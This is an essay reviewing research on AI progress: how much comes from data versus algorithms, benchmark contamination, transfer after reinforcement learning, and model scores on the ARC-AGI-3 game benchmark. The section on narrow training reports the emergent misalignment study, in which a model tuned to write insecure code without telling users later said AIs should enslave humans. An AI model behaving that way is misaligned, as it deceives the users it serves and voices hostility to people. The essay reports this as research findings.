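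Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports results that may help separate better data from better algorithms. Magic, which builds coding models, credits its gains to algorithmic efficiency. It needed 48 times less computation than DeepSeek's larger V4 model to reach the same loss on private code, and 127 times less on mathematical reasoning. Compared with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, it needed 47 times less on the same code but only 15 times less on mathematics. A better learning method alone would probably help about equally with both subjects. Magic's advantage was larger on mathematics against DeepSeek but larger on code against NVIDIA, which suggests that the companies used different mixtures of text and that part of each multiplier comes from the mixture.

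### A contest that keeps the text fixed

The NanoGPT speedrun isolates the effect of better algorithms more cleanly than these comparisons. Contestants try to train a small network to a target loss on a fixed collection of web text as fast as possible. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) used the speedrun's records to estimate progress since GPT-2. With the data and network size held fixed, the computation needed to reach the target loss fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year, or roughly 30-fold from 2019 to 2026.

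This is closer to a measure of sample efficiency than the multipliers above. Contestants can't shrink the network along with the text, so much of the saving probably came from using fewer tokens. That would be a much larger gain in learning from text than the 1.9-fold saving implied by Patel and Han's recipes. The difference may exist because contestants spent two years tuning one small network for a single target, while Patel and Han used recipes designed for general use. The contest's founder has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to work on larger networks.

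Gundlach used attempts to reproduce GPT-2 to estimate the contribution of data. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 model on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending for a passage. He used fewer than 30 billion tokens of selected educational text, while the original probably used about 100 billion. For the smallest GPT-2, the saving was about tenfold, which would raise the total gain since 2019 from about 30-fold to about 300-fold.

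Only part of this tenfold saving came from better text. OpenAI had probably trained on its text about ten times and had not used the best balance of weights and tokens. Gundlach guesses that better text, with the amount held fixed, accounted for a factor of only 2 to 4, and concludes that how developers used their data mattered more than the data itself. But the score comes from a single test, which the educational text may happen to suit. Gundlach finds the case for data more convincing on specialised benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems.

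### What people count as algorithmic progress

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). Across the studies in the review, including their error ranges, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 1.1 to 300 each year. Ho guesses that the factor is 10 when post-training is included, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50.

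Ho is uneasy about that number. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are nearly six years apart, so a tenfold gain every year would mean about a millionfold difference between them, yet their designs are fairly similar. Ho suggests two explanations, better data and improvements that grow with scale, and doubts that either is enough alone. For the year before the review, Ho leans towards data, because models had improved a lot with little growth in training computation.

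According to Ho, the best argument for data comes from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from improvements in data. Millidge compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3. Their designs and training methods are nearly identical, but Qwen3 is far more capable. Its developers trained it on more text, including a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and question-answering that resembles the benchmarks. Millidge likens this to preparing a child for an exam from birth. Llama 2 might still do better on text that nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

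Millidge acknowledges that this argument rests more on experience in the field than on detailed evidence. The two models also learned from different amounts of text, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the text's quality. Millidge proposed a cleaner test: train models with old and new recipes on both old and new data, using the same amount of computation. He expected the data to matter most. Patel and Han later ran a test of this kind and found that it did, but they used filtered web pages instead of the synthetic text that Millidge considers so important.

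Finished models are generally hard to compare. In a comment on Steven Byrnes's post on the subject, a reader pointed out that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, reached the same HellaSwag scores as two open models from 2023 with about a tenth of the computation, and took this as a sign of progress in algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books, which could explain the result equally well.

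In the post itself, Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides what people call algorithmic progress into five kinds:

1. Changes to the core learning method, such as the network's design or the optimizer. Apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, Byrnes guesses that these gave less than a tenfold gain from 2018 to early 2026.
2. Techniques that make long prompts practical, which Byrnes considers important but can't quantify.
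3. Engineering that gets more out of particular chips. This takes constant work but has a ceiling, because no chip can be more than fully used.
4. Better data, including work by experts, distillation and filtering.
5. New abilities that don't reduce to efficiency, such as handling images or reasoning at length before answering.

Byrnes suspects that some high estimates count the third kind twice. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of capacity, then buys more, and the larger cluster runs at only 40%. Its engineers then restore the rate to 60%. The company might report this as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but the growth in its number of chips already includes that gain.

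To check these categories, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs about $73 to train, nearly 600 times less than the roughly $43,000 GPT-2 cost in 2019. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better learning methods by 5, engineering by 2.5 and better data by 8. Byrnes chose these numbers to multiply to the right total, so they show only that the categories are compatible with the known drop in cost.

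| Analysis | Period | Yardstick | Multiplier from data | Multiplier from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Ten benchmarks | 12.0 | 3.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss | Not tested | 3,360, extrapolated |
| Gundlach | 2019–2026 | Loss for algorithms, HellaSwag for data | About 10, of which 2 to 4 from quality | About 30 |
| Byrnes | 2019–2026 | Reasoning and knowledge tests | 8, guessed | 5, guessed, plus 2.5 from engineering |

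The estimates for data since 2019 range from about 8 to 12. The estimates for algorithms vary much more, mainly because the analyses cover different years and scales. The figure of 3,360 includes the arrival of the Transformer, which the other three leave out because GPT-2 was already a Transformer.

### Whether synthetic data is data or an algorithm

Most of these categories lack clear boundaries, and synthetic data is the hardest to classify. Byrnes counts it as data. A commenter on the post objected that better synthetic data comes from better algorithms, and gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely from games against itself, so all of its training data came from the algorithm.

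Whether model-written text counts as data or as an algorithm can change which of the two appears to contribute more. Suppose models become 100 times more efficient, with a factor of 4 from better network design, 5 from better-chosen human text, and 5 from model-written text. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 70% of the gain if model-written text counts as data, and 35% if it counts as an algorithm.

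Filtering raises the same problem in Patel and Han's experiment. Most of the newer collections came from the same web archive, and the main change was in the programs that extracted and selected the pages. Anyone who counts those programs as algorithms could attribute nearly all of the 12-fold gain to algorithms. Reinforcement learning is even harder to divide between data and algorithms, because practice tasks and the method that learns from them are of little use without each other.

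The measured gain from distillation depends on which training computation is counted. Ho cites DistilBERT, a small model distilled from a larger one, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took about 3% as much computation to train. Counting only the small model's training gives a multiplier of about 33. If BERT's training is 100 units of computation and is counted too, the total is 103 units, so distilling a single small model saves nothing. If ten small models are distilled from BERT, each accounts for its own 3 units plus a tenth of BERT's 100, and the multiplier is about 8.

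When measuring sample efficiency, it is useful to ask whether the learner received new information from outside. Yang and colleagues had a model write new documents based only on its own training collection. The model got more out of the same human text, which counts as better learning. When a small model learns from a larger one, a full count of its data has to include the text that trained the larger model.

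## Experiments on how far training carries over to other tasks

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, compared language models to a student who has over-prepared for one kind of competition in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with Patel. He described one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every problem and memorises the techniques, and another who practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever says models are like the first student but drilled even more heavily, because developers collect every past competition problem and then generate variations on them.

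A high score after 100 hours of practice must come mostly from ability the student already had, while 10,000 hours could produce the same score without much wider ability. The comparison doesn't show that drill teaches nothing else. Sutskever also suspects that developers draw on public tests when they design practice tasks, because they want good scores at release. Scores would then overstate ability even if practice carried over fairly well.

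Sutskever doubts that evolution gave people a special talent for mathematics or programming, because both are too recent, and concludes that people probably just learn better than models do. This is a good argument against inherited knowledge of programming, but a weaker one against inherited reward functions that help people learn any subject.

To find out how far training carries over, researchers have to train a model on one kind of task and test it on others. Before they could easily do that, they looked for a relationship between what was in models' training data and what the models got right.

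### Facts and concepts that appear often in training

In a 2023 study, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted how many pretraining documents mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, a large open model, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around ten thousand. In 2024, Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that connect images with text. Accuracy on a concept rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of examples.

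Patel's third claim, that data helps mainly on tasks close to it, is easiest to support for facts, because a model can't use general ability to work out where an obscure painter was born. Skills are harder to count, so researchers need some measure of how close a piece of training text is to a test question.

Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content lie near each other. They then calculated the density of training text around each test question q:

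density(q) = (1/n) × the sum of K(distance from q to text i) over all n training texts

The function K shrinks as the distance grows. If it shrinks quickly, only near copies of the question count, but if it shrinks slowly, texts on the same general topic count too.

They tested the measure by varying the density directly. They paraphrased 1,000 questions from a test of academic knowledge, mixed the paraphrases into about 100,000 training examples, and trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. Accuracy on those questions rose with the number of paraphrases, and further when the training data also included an exact copy of each question.

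The relationship between the density of training text and how well a model predicts was much less clear in ordinary pretraining data. Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared a model's predictions with the 3.5 billion pieces of text it had learned from. The model predicted text in denser regions slightly better when they estimated density from the 1,000 nearest pieces, but worse when they used a random sample of the training text.

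Even a consistent correlation between training overlap and performance can be misleading. *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks* (2020) found that models did better on common-sense questions that overlapped with their pretraining text, but warned that those questions might be easier. For example, people write more about dropped glasses than about broken centrifuges, and a question about a dropped glass is probably easier even for someone who has never read about one.

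### Moving the training text towards a test

Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the test fixed and changing the training text. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, did this with a simple measure of closeness that compares only how often words occur:

cross-entropy = −Σ Q(w) × log₂ P(w)

Q(w) is the word w's share of the words in the test, and P(w) is its share of the words in the training text. A word that makes up one in a million words of the training text adds about 20 bits multiplied by Q(w). The total is low when words common in the test are also common in the training text.

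Researchers trained models of three sizes on four collections of web text and tested them on ten benchmarks. Collections with lower cross-entropy gave higher accuracy on each benchmark, but this was only a correlation, since the collections also differed in quality and style. So the researchers filtered one collection, DCLM, to keep only the documents that best matched the vocabulary of seven chosen tests. They trained each 1.34-billion-weight model on 70 billion tokens and varied only how strictly they selected the text.

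Average accuracy on the seven tests rose steadily as the selection became stricter, by about 14 percentage points for each bit of cross-entropy. The strictest selection, which kept 20% of the documents, raised average accuracy by about 4 points. Average accuracy on four other tests showed no trend. Removing documents that overlapped with the tests reduced a 4.1-point improvement to 3.4 points, so copied test questions explain little of the gain.

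This is good evidence that closeness itself raises scores and that the benefit is mostly limited to the chosen tests. But the effect is small, and the scoring method favours it. The option to which a model assigned the highest probability counted as its answer, which rewards familiar wording more than requiring the model to work out an answer would. The measure also failed to rank the collections correctly for tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English. Kim, Chung and colleagues did not test whether the effect persists after post-training.

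In *Benchmark Shadows*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) claim more broadly that training data aligned with benchmarks improves narrow scores but limits a model's general development. Their evidence for this is weaker. They trained models with 0.6 billion weights and made the first half of the training text less varied, in one run by repeating a tenth of it ten times and in another by having a model rewrite it in more standard language. The second half was the same varied text in every run.

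The main results are statistics about the models' weights rather than their abilities. At the end of training, 78.6% of the weight matrices in the ordinary model fell in a range associated with healthy learning, compared with 77.2% with rewritten data and 81.3% with repeated data. Changing only the learning-rate schedule had a far larger effect, lowering the figure to 61.2%. Zou and colleagues also compare finished models. AndesVL reads documents as well as its rivals but scores 27.1 on a visual mathematics test, compared with their 51.6 and 54.4. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that training data may not be the cause, because the models differ in many other ways.

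### Training on reworded test questions

Developers try to remove test questions from their training data, but their filters mainly look for matching strings of words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for training examples that restate test questions in different words. They could do this because the Olmo 3 team had published its training data. They searched all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, using embeddings to find candidates and language models to judge them.

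Every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, had at least one such duplicate, as did 76% of the problems checked from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. None of the standard filters tested removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

They then measured the effect of training on duplicates. They divided each test in half, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves and on a related test. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the worked answers used for training.

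| Test and training data | Score before | Half used for duplicates | Other half | Related test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, regenerated duplicates | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 28.3% to 29.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3% to 49.2% |
| MBPP, reworded duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3% to 67.0% |

MuSR consists of reasoning problems set in short stories. After training on this kind of problem, the model scored about 20 points higher on stories it had never seen, but no higher on True Detective, a different collection of mysteries. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning that the model learns to do one test, including its unseen questions, without improving at related ones. Training on text about a similar topic barely helped, so the gain came from training on the same kind of problem.

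The evidence against wider transfer is weak, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on True Detective, and a test that hard can't show a moderate improvement. The MBPP result is evidence for wider transfer, since training on reworded problems raised the score on HumanEval, a separate programming test, by almost 12 points. Training on exact copies did not, perhaps because the model could memorise them. On a third test, of logic puzzles, exact copies helped and reworded ones mostly did not.

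In another experiment, each duplicated question had 4 duplicates among 10,000 training examples, close to the rate the researchers estimated for real data. Three models trained with the duplicates scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR questions than they did without them. The duplicates together made up 5% of the training examples and all served one test, so the overall amount was not quite realistic. Still, the result suggests that a few hundred examples can raise a trained model's score on a familiar kind of problem.

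Spiesberger and colleagues raise the objection to their own project that shallow generalization might be enough if developers can bring every common task close to the training data. The blogger shash42, in *Does "generalization" generalize?*, agrees that developers can now train for any test they can describe, without seeing its questions, but points out that the number of describable tasks grows combinatorially and that people find new uses for each model as soon as it appears. The post treats generalization as a matter of how far a model can extrapolate from what it has seen, and notes that models handle many unfamiliar programming requests, especially those that combine familiar ones.

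### Reinforcement learning in one domain, tests in others

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) offers a cleaner test of transfer, because researchers can train a model on mathematics alone and then give it law or programming questions. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the domains the models had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

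Results varied widely around these averages. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in the domains they were trained on. Three of the 18 lost between 23 and 28 points in other domains, while the remaining 15 gained an average of 1.3 points there. Results differed sharply even between two models that the same project had trained on programming. The one with 7 billion weights gained 30 points in programming and lost 23 elsewhere, while the one with 14 billion gained about 25 points in both.

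Some losses may reflect changes in how a model presents its answers, not lost knowledge. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that practice on code could make a base model, one with no post-training, give answers in inconsistent formats that the scoring program couldn't read. In a model that already followed instructions, practice on code improved scores on most other tests.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They trained one copy on mathematics, one on programming and one on subjects such as law and medicine, using 40,000 problems for each. Training on mathematics raised mathematics scores by 3.1 points but lowered the average score in the other domains by 1.8 points, although programming scores improved. No copy made a statistically significant gain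 across the domains it was not trained on.

They conclude that gains carry over between tasks with similar patterns of reasoning, such as mathematics and programming, but two of their results don't fully fit this. A Llama model given the same mathematics training gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere. The copy trained on law, medicine and similar subjects improved significantly in mathematics but got worse at the subjects in its training.

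Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation for the last result in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights on 3,000 examples from each of six domains. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science after practice in almost any domain, but they improved much less at logic puzzles, questions about tables, and predicting a program's output unless they practised those tasks directly. The likely reason is that Qwen's pretraining had already included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so practice of any kind could bring that knowledge out.

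If so, transfer depends on how well earlier training prepared the model for the new task and on how similar that task is to the practice. This is hard to confirm because Qwen's pretraining data isn't public. Cheng and colleagues infer its contents from general knowledge of how developers train such models.

In their larger training runs, some kinds of training carried over little to other tasks. A model with 7 billion weights trained on all six domains scored 39.4 out of 100 on logic-grid puzzles, while three models built from the same base model but trained mainly on mathematics or science scored 1.0 or less. The choice of problems within a domain also affected the results. Training on harder mathematics problems raised the score on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, from 15.8% to 21.7%, but lowered the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 82.3% to 73.1%.

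The studies disagree about which domains help which. Hu, Zhu and colleagues found that practice in mathematics improved programming, but *Can One Domain Help Others?* found that it often made programming worse. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates guaranteed minimum accuracies for four specialist models, each tested in the other three domains. Nine of the twelve combinations had a higher guarantee than the model had before training. Mathematics helped other domains most and gained least from them, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that almost any practice improves mathematics. Differences between starting models probably explain much of the conflict, since practice has less ability left to bring out in a model that already reasons well.

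### Gains that reach distant tasks

Some experiments have found much wider transfer. *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on games and measured gains of 21.8% in algebra and 13.1% on a group of tasks it calls cognition. The model remained poor at the games themselves. It may have learned a useful habit, such as checking an answer against the rules, or it may only have learned to finish its answers properly.

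*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports broad gains on a more practical task, predicting how a computer environment will respond to an action, such as what a terminal will print after a command. The researchers took a model that had not been trained on this kind of prediction and trained it only on terminals. It also got better at predicting the responses of software projects, search tools and other programs. *Qwen-AgentWorld* attributes this to general knowledge of how environments respond to actions and how errors spread.

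The gains in the other environments appeared within the first 10 training steps, which seems early for a model to have learned much about how computers behave. It may first have learned that its task was to act as the environment instead of helping the user. All four environments share that task, but they use different formats, so copying one layout can't explain the gains.

| Experiment | Starting model | Practice | Change in the practised domain | Change elsewhere |
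|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu, Zhu and colleagues | Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | Mathematics | +3.1 points | −1.8 points |
| Hu, Zhu and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | Mathematics | +6.5 points | +1.4 points |
| *REASONING GYM* | Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | Games | Poor results | Algebra +21.8%, cognition +13.1% |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | Qwen3.5, 35 billion weights | Predicting terminal output | +14.2 points | Software +11.5, search +11.8, other tools +5.0 points |

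Similar subject matter is a poor guide to which training tasks will help with a new one. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained models to act in simulated environments and ranked them by their success in environments they had not trained on. Models trained on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, did better at household chores described in text than models trained on online shopping. On simple science experiments, the models trained on online shopping did best and those trained on household chores did worst, even though chores and experiments both involve moving through rooms and handling objects.

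The type of reward matters as well as the domain. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) kept the training method and number of prompts the same and varied only the source of the prompts and the reward. Practice on open-ended conversation, scored by a model trained on human preferences, brought large gains in conversation, reasoning and programming. Practice scored by automatic checks improved reasoning but helped conversation much less. This is evidence against a strict version of the third claim. However, the scoring model had learned from many human judgments, so the improvement relied on more data than the prompts alone.

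Transfer within a subject is easier to find. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model trained to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements also improved on four ordinary mathematics tests that had contributed no training examples. The gain came from reinforcement learning, not from the earlier stage of imitating worked solutions.

### Training on one example or a few hundred

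Post-training on very little data can raise a model's mathematics scores, which suggests that not every skill needs a large supply of examples. In 2025, a study led by Yiping Wang used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights repeatedly on a single problem. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Giving answers in the expected format accounted for all but 8.6 points of that rise. *LIMO*, a study led by Yixin Ye the same year, trained a much larger Qwen model on about 800 carefully selected worked solutions, after which the model solved more than half of a set of AIME problems.

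One problem can't contain the techniques needed for hundreds of others, so the model must have learned most of them earlier. *LIMO* likewise argues that a few good demonstrations are enough when pretraining has already supplied the knowledge. Cheng and colleagues describe Qwen models that improved even when they were rewarded at random or for wrong answers. These rewards worked much less well on other model families.

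The results show that a trained model sometimes needs almost no new data to become much more useful. But the model had already learned this skill in pretraining, so the results don't show that it can learn an unfamiliar one from a single example. Patel's question about a new skill remains open.

Researchers also disagree about whether longer reinforcement learning teaches anything new. Many test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt:

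pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves each of two problems on 2% of its attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 2% to 45%. But if it gets 64 attempts at each problem, its average chance of solving a problem at least once has fallen from 73% to about 50%, because it is almost certain to solve the first problem and can no longer solve the second.

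A 2025 study led by Yang Yue found this kind of crossover and concluded that current reinforcement learning doesn't give models fundamentally new abilities. Cheng and colleagues found that the crossover depends on the task and the model. On AIME, their smaller trained model lost its advantage at 64 attempts, but the larger one kept it throughout. On logic-grid puzzles, both trained models solved problems that their starting models did not solve within the number of attempts tested. Sampling settings that made the trained models' answers more varied also improved their chances over many attempts. Another study they cite, led by Mingjie Liu, found that models developed new strategies after prolonged training, especially where the starting model had struggled.

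### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Training on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves on unrelated ones. A 2025 study led by Jan Betley trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. For instance, it said that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

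They also trained a model on the same flawed code in conversations where the user had requested it for a computer security class. That model did not become hostile. The first model therefore generalized from something the original examples implied about the kind of assistant that would write the code, rather than from the code itself.

This shows that a few thousand narrow examples can change a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks, but it is only indirect evidence about learning skills. GPT-4o could already write hostile text, because its pretraining data contained plenty of it, and the further training made it more likely to do so. A tendency that a model can express in any conversation may spread easily, while a skill such as drafting a tax return requires knowledge that flawed code doesn't contain.

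### Separating a new skill from an old one

To show that training taught a new skill, researchers have to start with a model that lacks it. They can search an open model's training data for the test problems, though they need to look for reworded versions as well as copies. Or they can invent a task after the model's training has ended, with rules that no existing text describes.

They would then train several copies of the model with the same number of examples and steps. One copy would practise the new task, another would practise an unrelated task, and a third would earn rewards only for giving answers in the right format. The third is important because format accounted for most of the gain in the one-example experiment. They would also repeat each run to measure how much the results vary by chance. That variation could be large, judging by the 18 models that Hu, Zhu and colleagues compared.

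Tests should cover a range of distances: unseen examples of the practised task, the same skill in a different setting, and tasks that share only a general way of reasoning. The starting model needs to score above chance on the more distant tests, which it did not do on True Detective. Researchers should also give the starting model many attempts at the new task, and a few worked examples in its prompt. If it then succeeds, training has mostly made an existing ability more reliable.

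Some ambiguity would remain, because a model that succeeds once in a million attempts will appear to lack the skill in any test of realistic size. But the star-graph experiment by Prakash and Buvanesh comes close to this design on a small scale. Practice on easier graphs, as long as they weren't too easy, gave their model an ability it had effectively lacked.

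## Tests of learning unfamiliar tasks

A trained model can learn a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. To measure how many examples it needs, researchers have to give it a task that did not exist when its training ended. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes close to this. The foundation also runs the two earlier ARC benchmarks, which use coloured-grid puzzles.

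### A game without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five action keys, undo a move or click a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which object the player controls or what counts as winning. A model is told only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to format its replies. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has worked out so far.

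The games contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". Players need only basic assumptions, such as that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. The designers also check that the games differ, and treat two games as too alike if a single program that can play both is less than half the combined length of two separate programs.

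The score for each completed level depends on the number of actions:

level score = (h / a)², up to a limit of 115%

Here a is the number of actions the model took and h is a human baseline. A model scores 100% if it needs as many actions as the baseline, 25% if it needs twice as many, and 1% if it needs ten times as many. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last a third.

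Each action shows the player how the game responds, so the action count is close to the number of examples a learner needs. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats action efficiency and learning efficiency as the same thing, but the count also includes the moves needed to carry out a solution the player already understands. It leaves out thinking, so a model can reason at length before acting without hurting its score, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out. The human players had 90 minutes for about nine games and earned a bonus for each game they solved, but not for using fewer actions, so it often made sense for them to press a key and see what happened.

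A total score also combines two kinds of success: finishing levels and using few actions. A model that finishes three of five levels in the same number of actions as humans and then gets stuck scores 40%. So does a model that finishes all five in about 1.6 times the human number of actions. A rising score can therefore mean that models understand more games, need fewer actions in each, or both.

### What the human baseline measures

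ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people on a panel of about ten finished each one. A typical person finishes far fewer. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 458 members of the public who played at a test centre in San Francisco, with one attempt per game. For the 25 public games, the published counts add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one of these games finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did.

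The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. ARC Prize first used the second-best player's count, but found that one lucky early choice could set a standard nobody else could reach. The median excludes people who didn't finish the level, so on hard levels it reflects better-than-average players. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, so a model that scores 100% is well ahead of a typical tester.

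### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the four leading models it tested scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. The table gives later scores on the 55 games that ARC Prize keeps for testing commercial models. These scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, its reports on individual models, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider |
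|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups run the same trained model but retain different information. The standard setup keeps only the notes the model writes in its visible replies and discards the private reasoning behind each move. The adapted one keeps that reasoning and has the model summarise the conversation when it grows too long. OpenAI showed in July that these two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it produced to a sixth.

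OpenAI found that under the standard setup the model had to work out the game again at every move. It also lost its oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, which is about 42 full screens of 4,096 cells at one character per cell. A person takes about 50 actions to finish one level of a public game, so a model could lose the record of how the level began before reaching the end.

ARC Prize defends the standard setup because it treats every company's model alike, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It also thinks a truly general system should be able to decide for itself what to write down. These are good reasons to use the standard setup for ranking models, but the adapted setup is better for comparing models with people, because human players don't forget their reasoning as soon as they make a move.

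ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that, with the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The model built a compact notation for each game, recording where objects were, what the controls did and which moves it planned. By this measure, it learns an unfamiliar game from less experience than a person does. But its best run cost about $340 a game, while the human players cost about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

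ARC Prize had expected models to need more exploration than people even in the games they solved. That is still true of methods that try many moves blindly, but leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have understood how a game works. Most of the rise since March therefore probably came from understanding games that earlier models never understood, and a smaller part came from needing fewer actions in each game.

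### Better learning or closer training data

Scores this high could mean that models have become better at learning in general, or that their training data now covers this kind of puzzle. The second explanation would support Patel's view that progress comes from more task-specific data.

The earlier benchmarks give some support to each reading. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores on the first version of ARC-AGI stayed below 20% from its release in 2019 until 2024, while language models grew enormously. The foundation says that models trained only to predict text still do badly on it. Scores rose when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason at length before answering. On the harder second version, o3 scored 3% in 2025, compared with an average of 60% for people (*OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*). GPT-6.2 Astra now scores 95.8% on it.

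The foundation credits reasoning with the first real progress on these puzzles, but thinks that heavy training on similar puzzles inflated later scores. A developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. As evidence, the foundation cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. In its reasoning, the model matched the number 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC's files do, although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or given a colour code. This is good evidence that ARC puzzles were in the training data, although the model could also have learned the code from public web pages about ARC. The test doesn't show how much training on the puzzles raised the score.

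Claude Opus 5, which nearly quadrupled the previous ARC-AGI-3 record in July, was the first model suspected of having been trained on games similar to the benchmark's. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) attributes the result to strong logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the games' format became public and could have trained it on similar ones. However, ARC Prize had released a preview in July 2025 that developers of earlier models could also have used, which weakens the evidence from timing.

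Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. It scored 43.4, about the same as Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on data from the genre.

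Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a conventional puzzle can't test novelty and that one bad result may be a fluke. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC games, despite being far behind overall. Ning later agreed that the gains on Witness were broad, though much smaller than those on ARC. The exchange doesn't rule out either explanation, but the smaller gains on Witness are the strongest sign that some of the ARC gain was specific to ARC.

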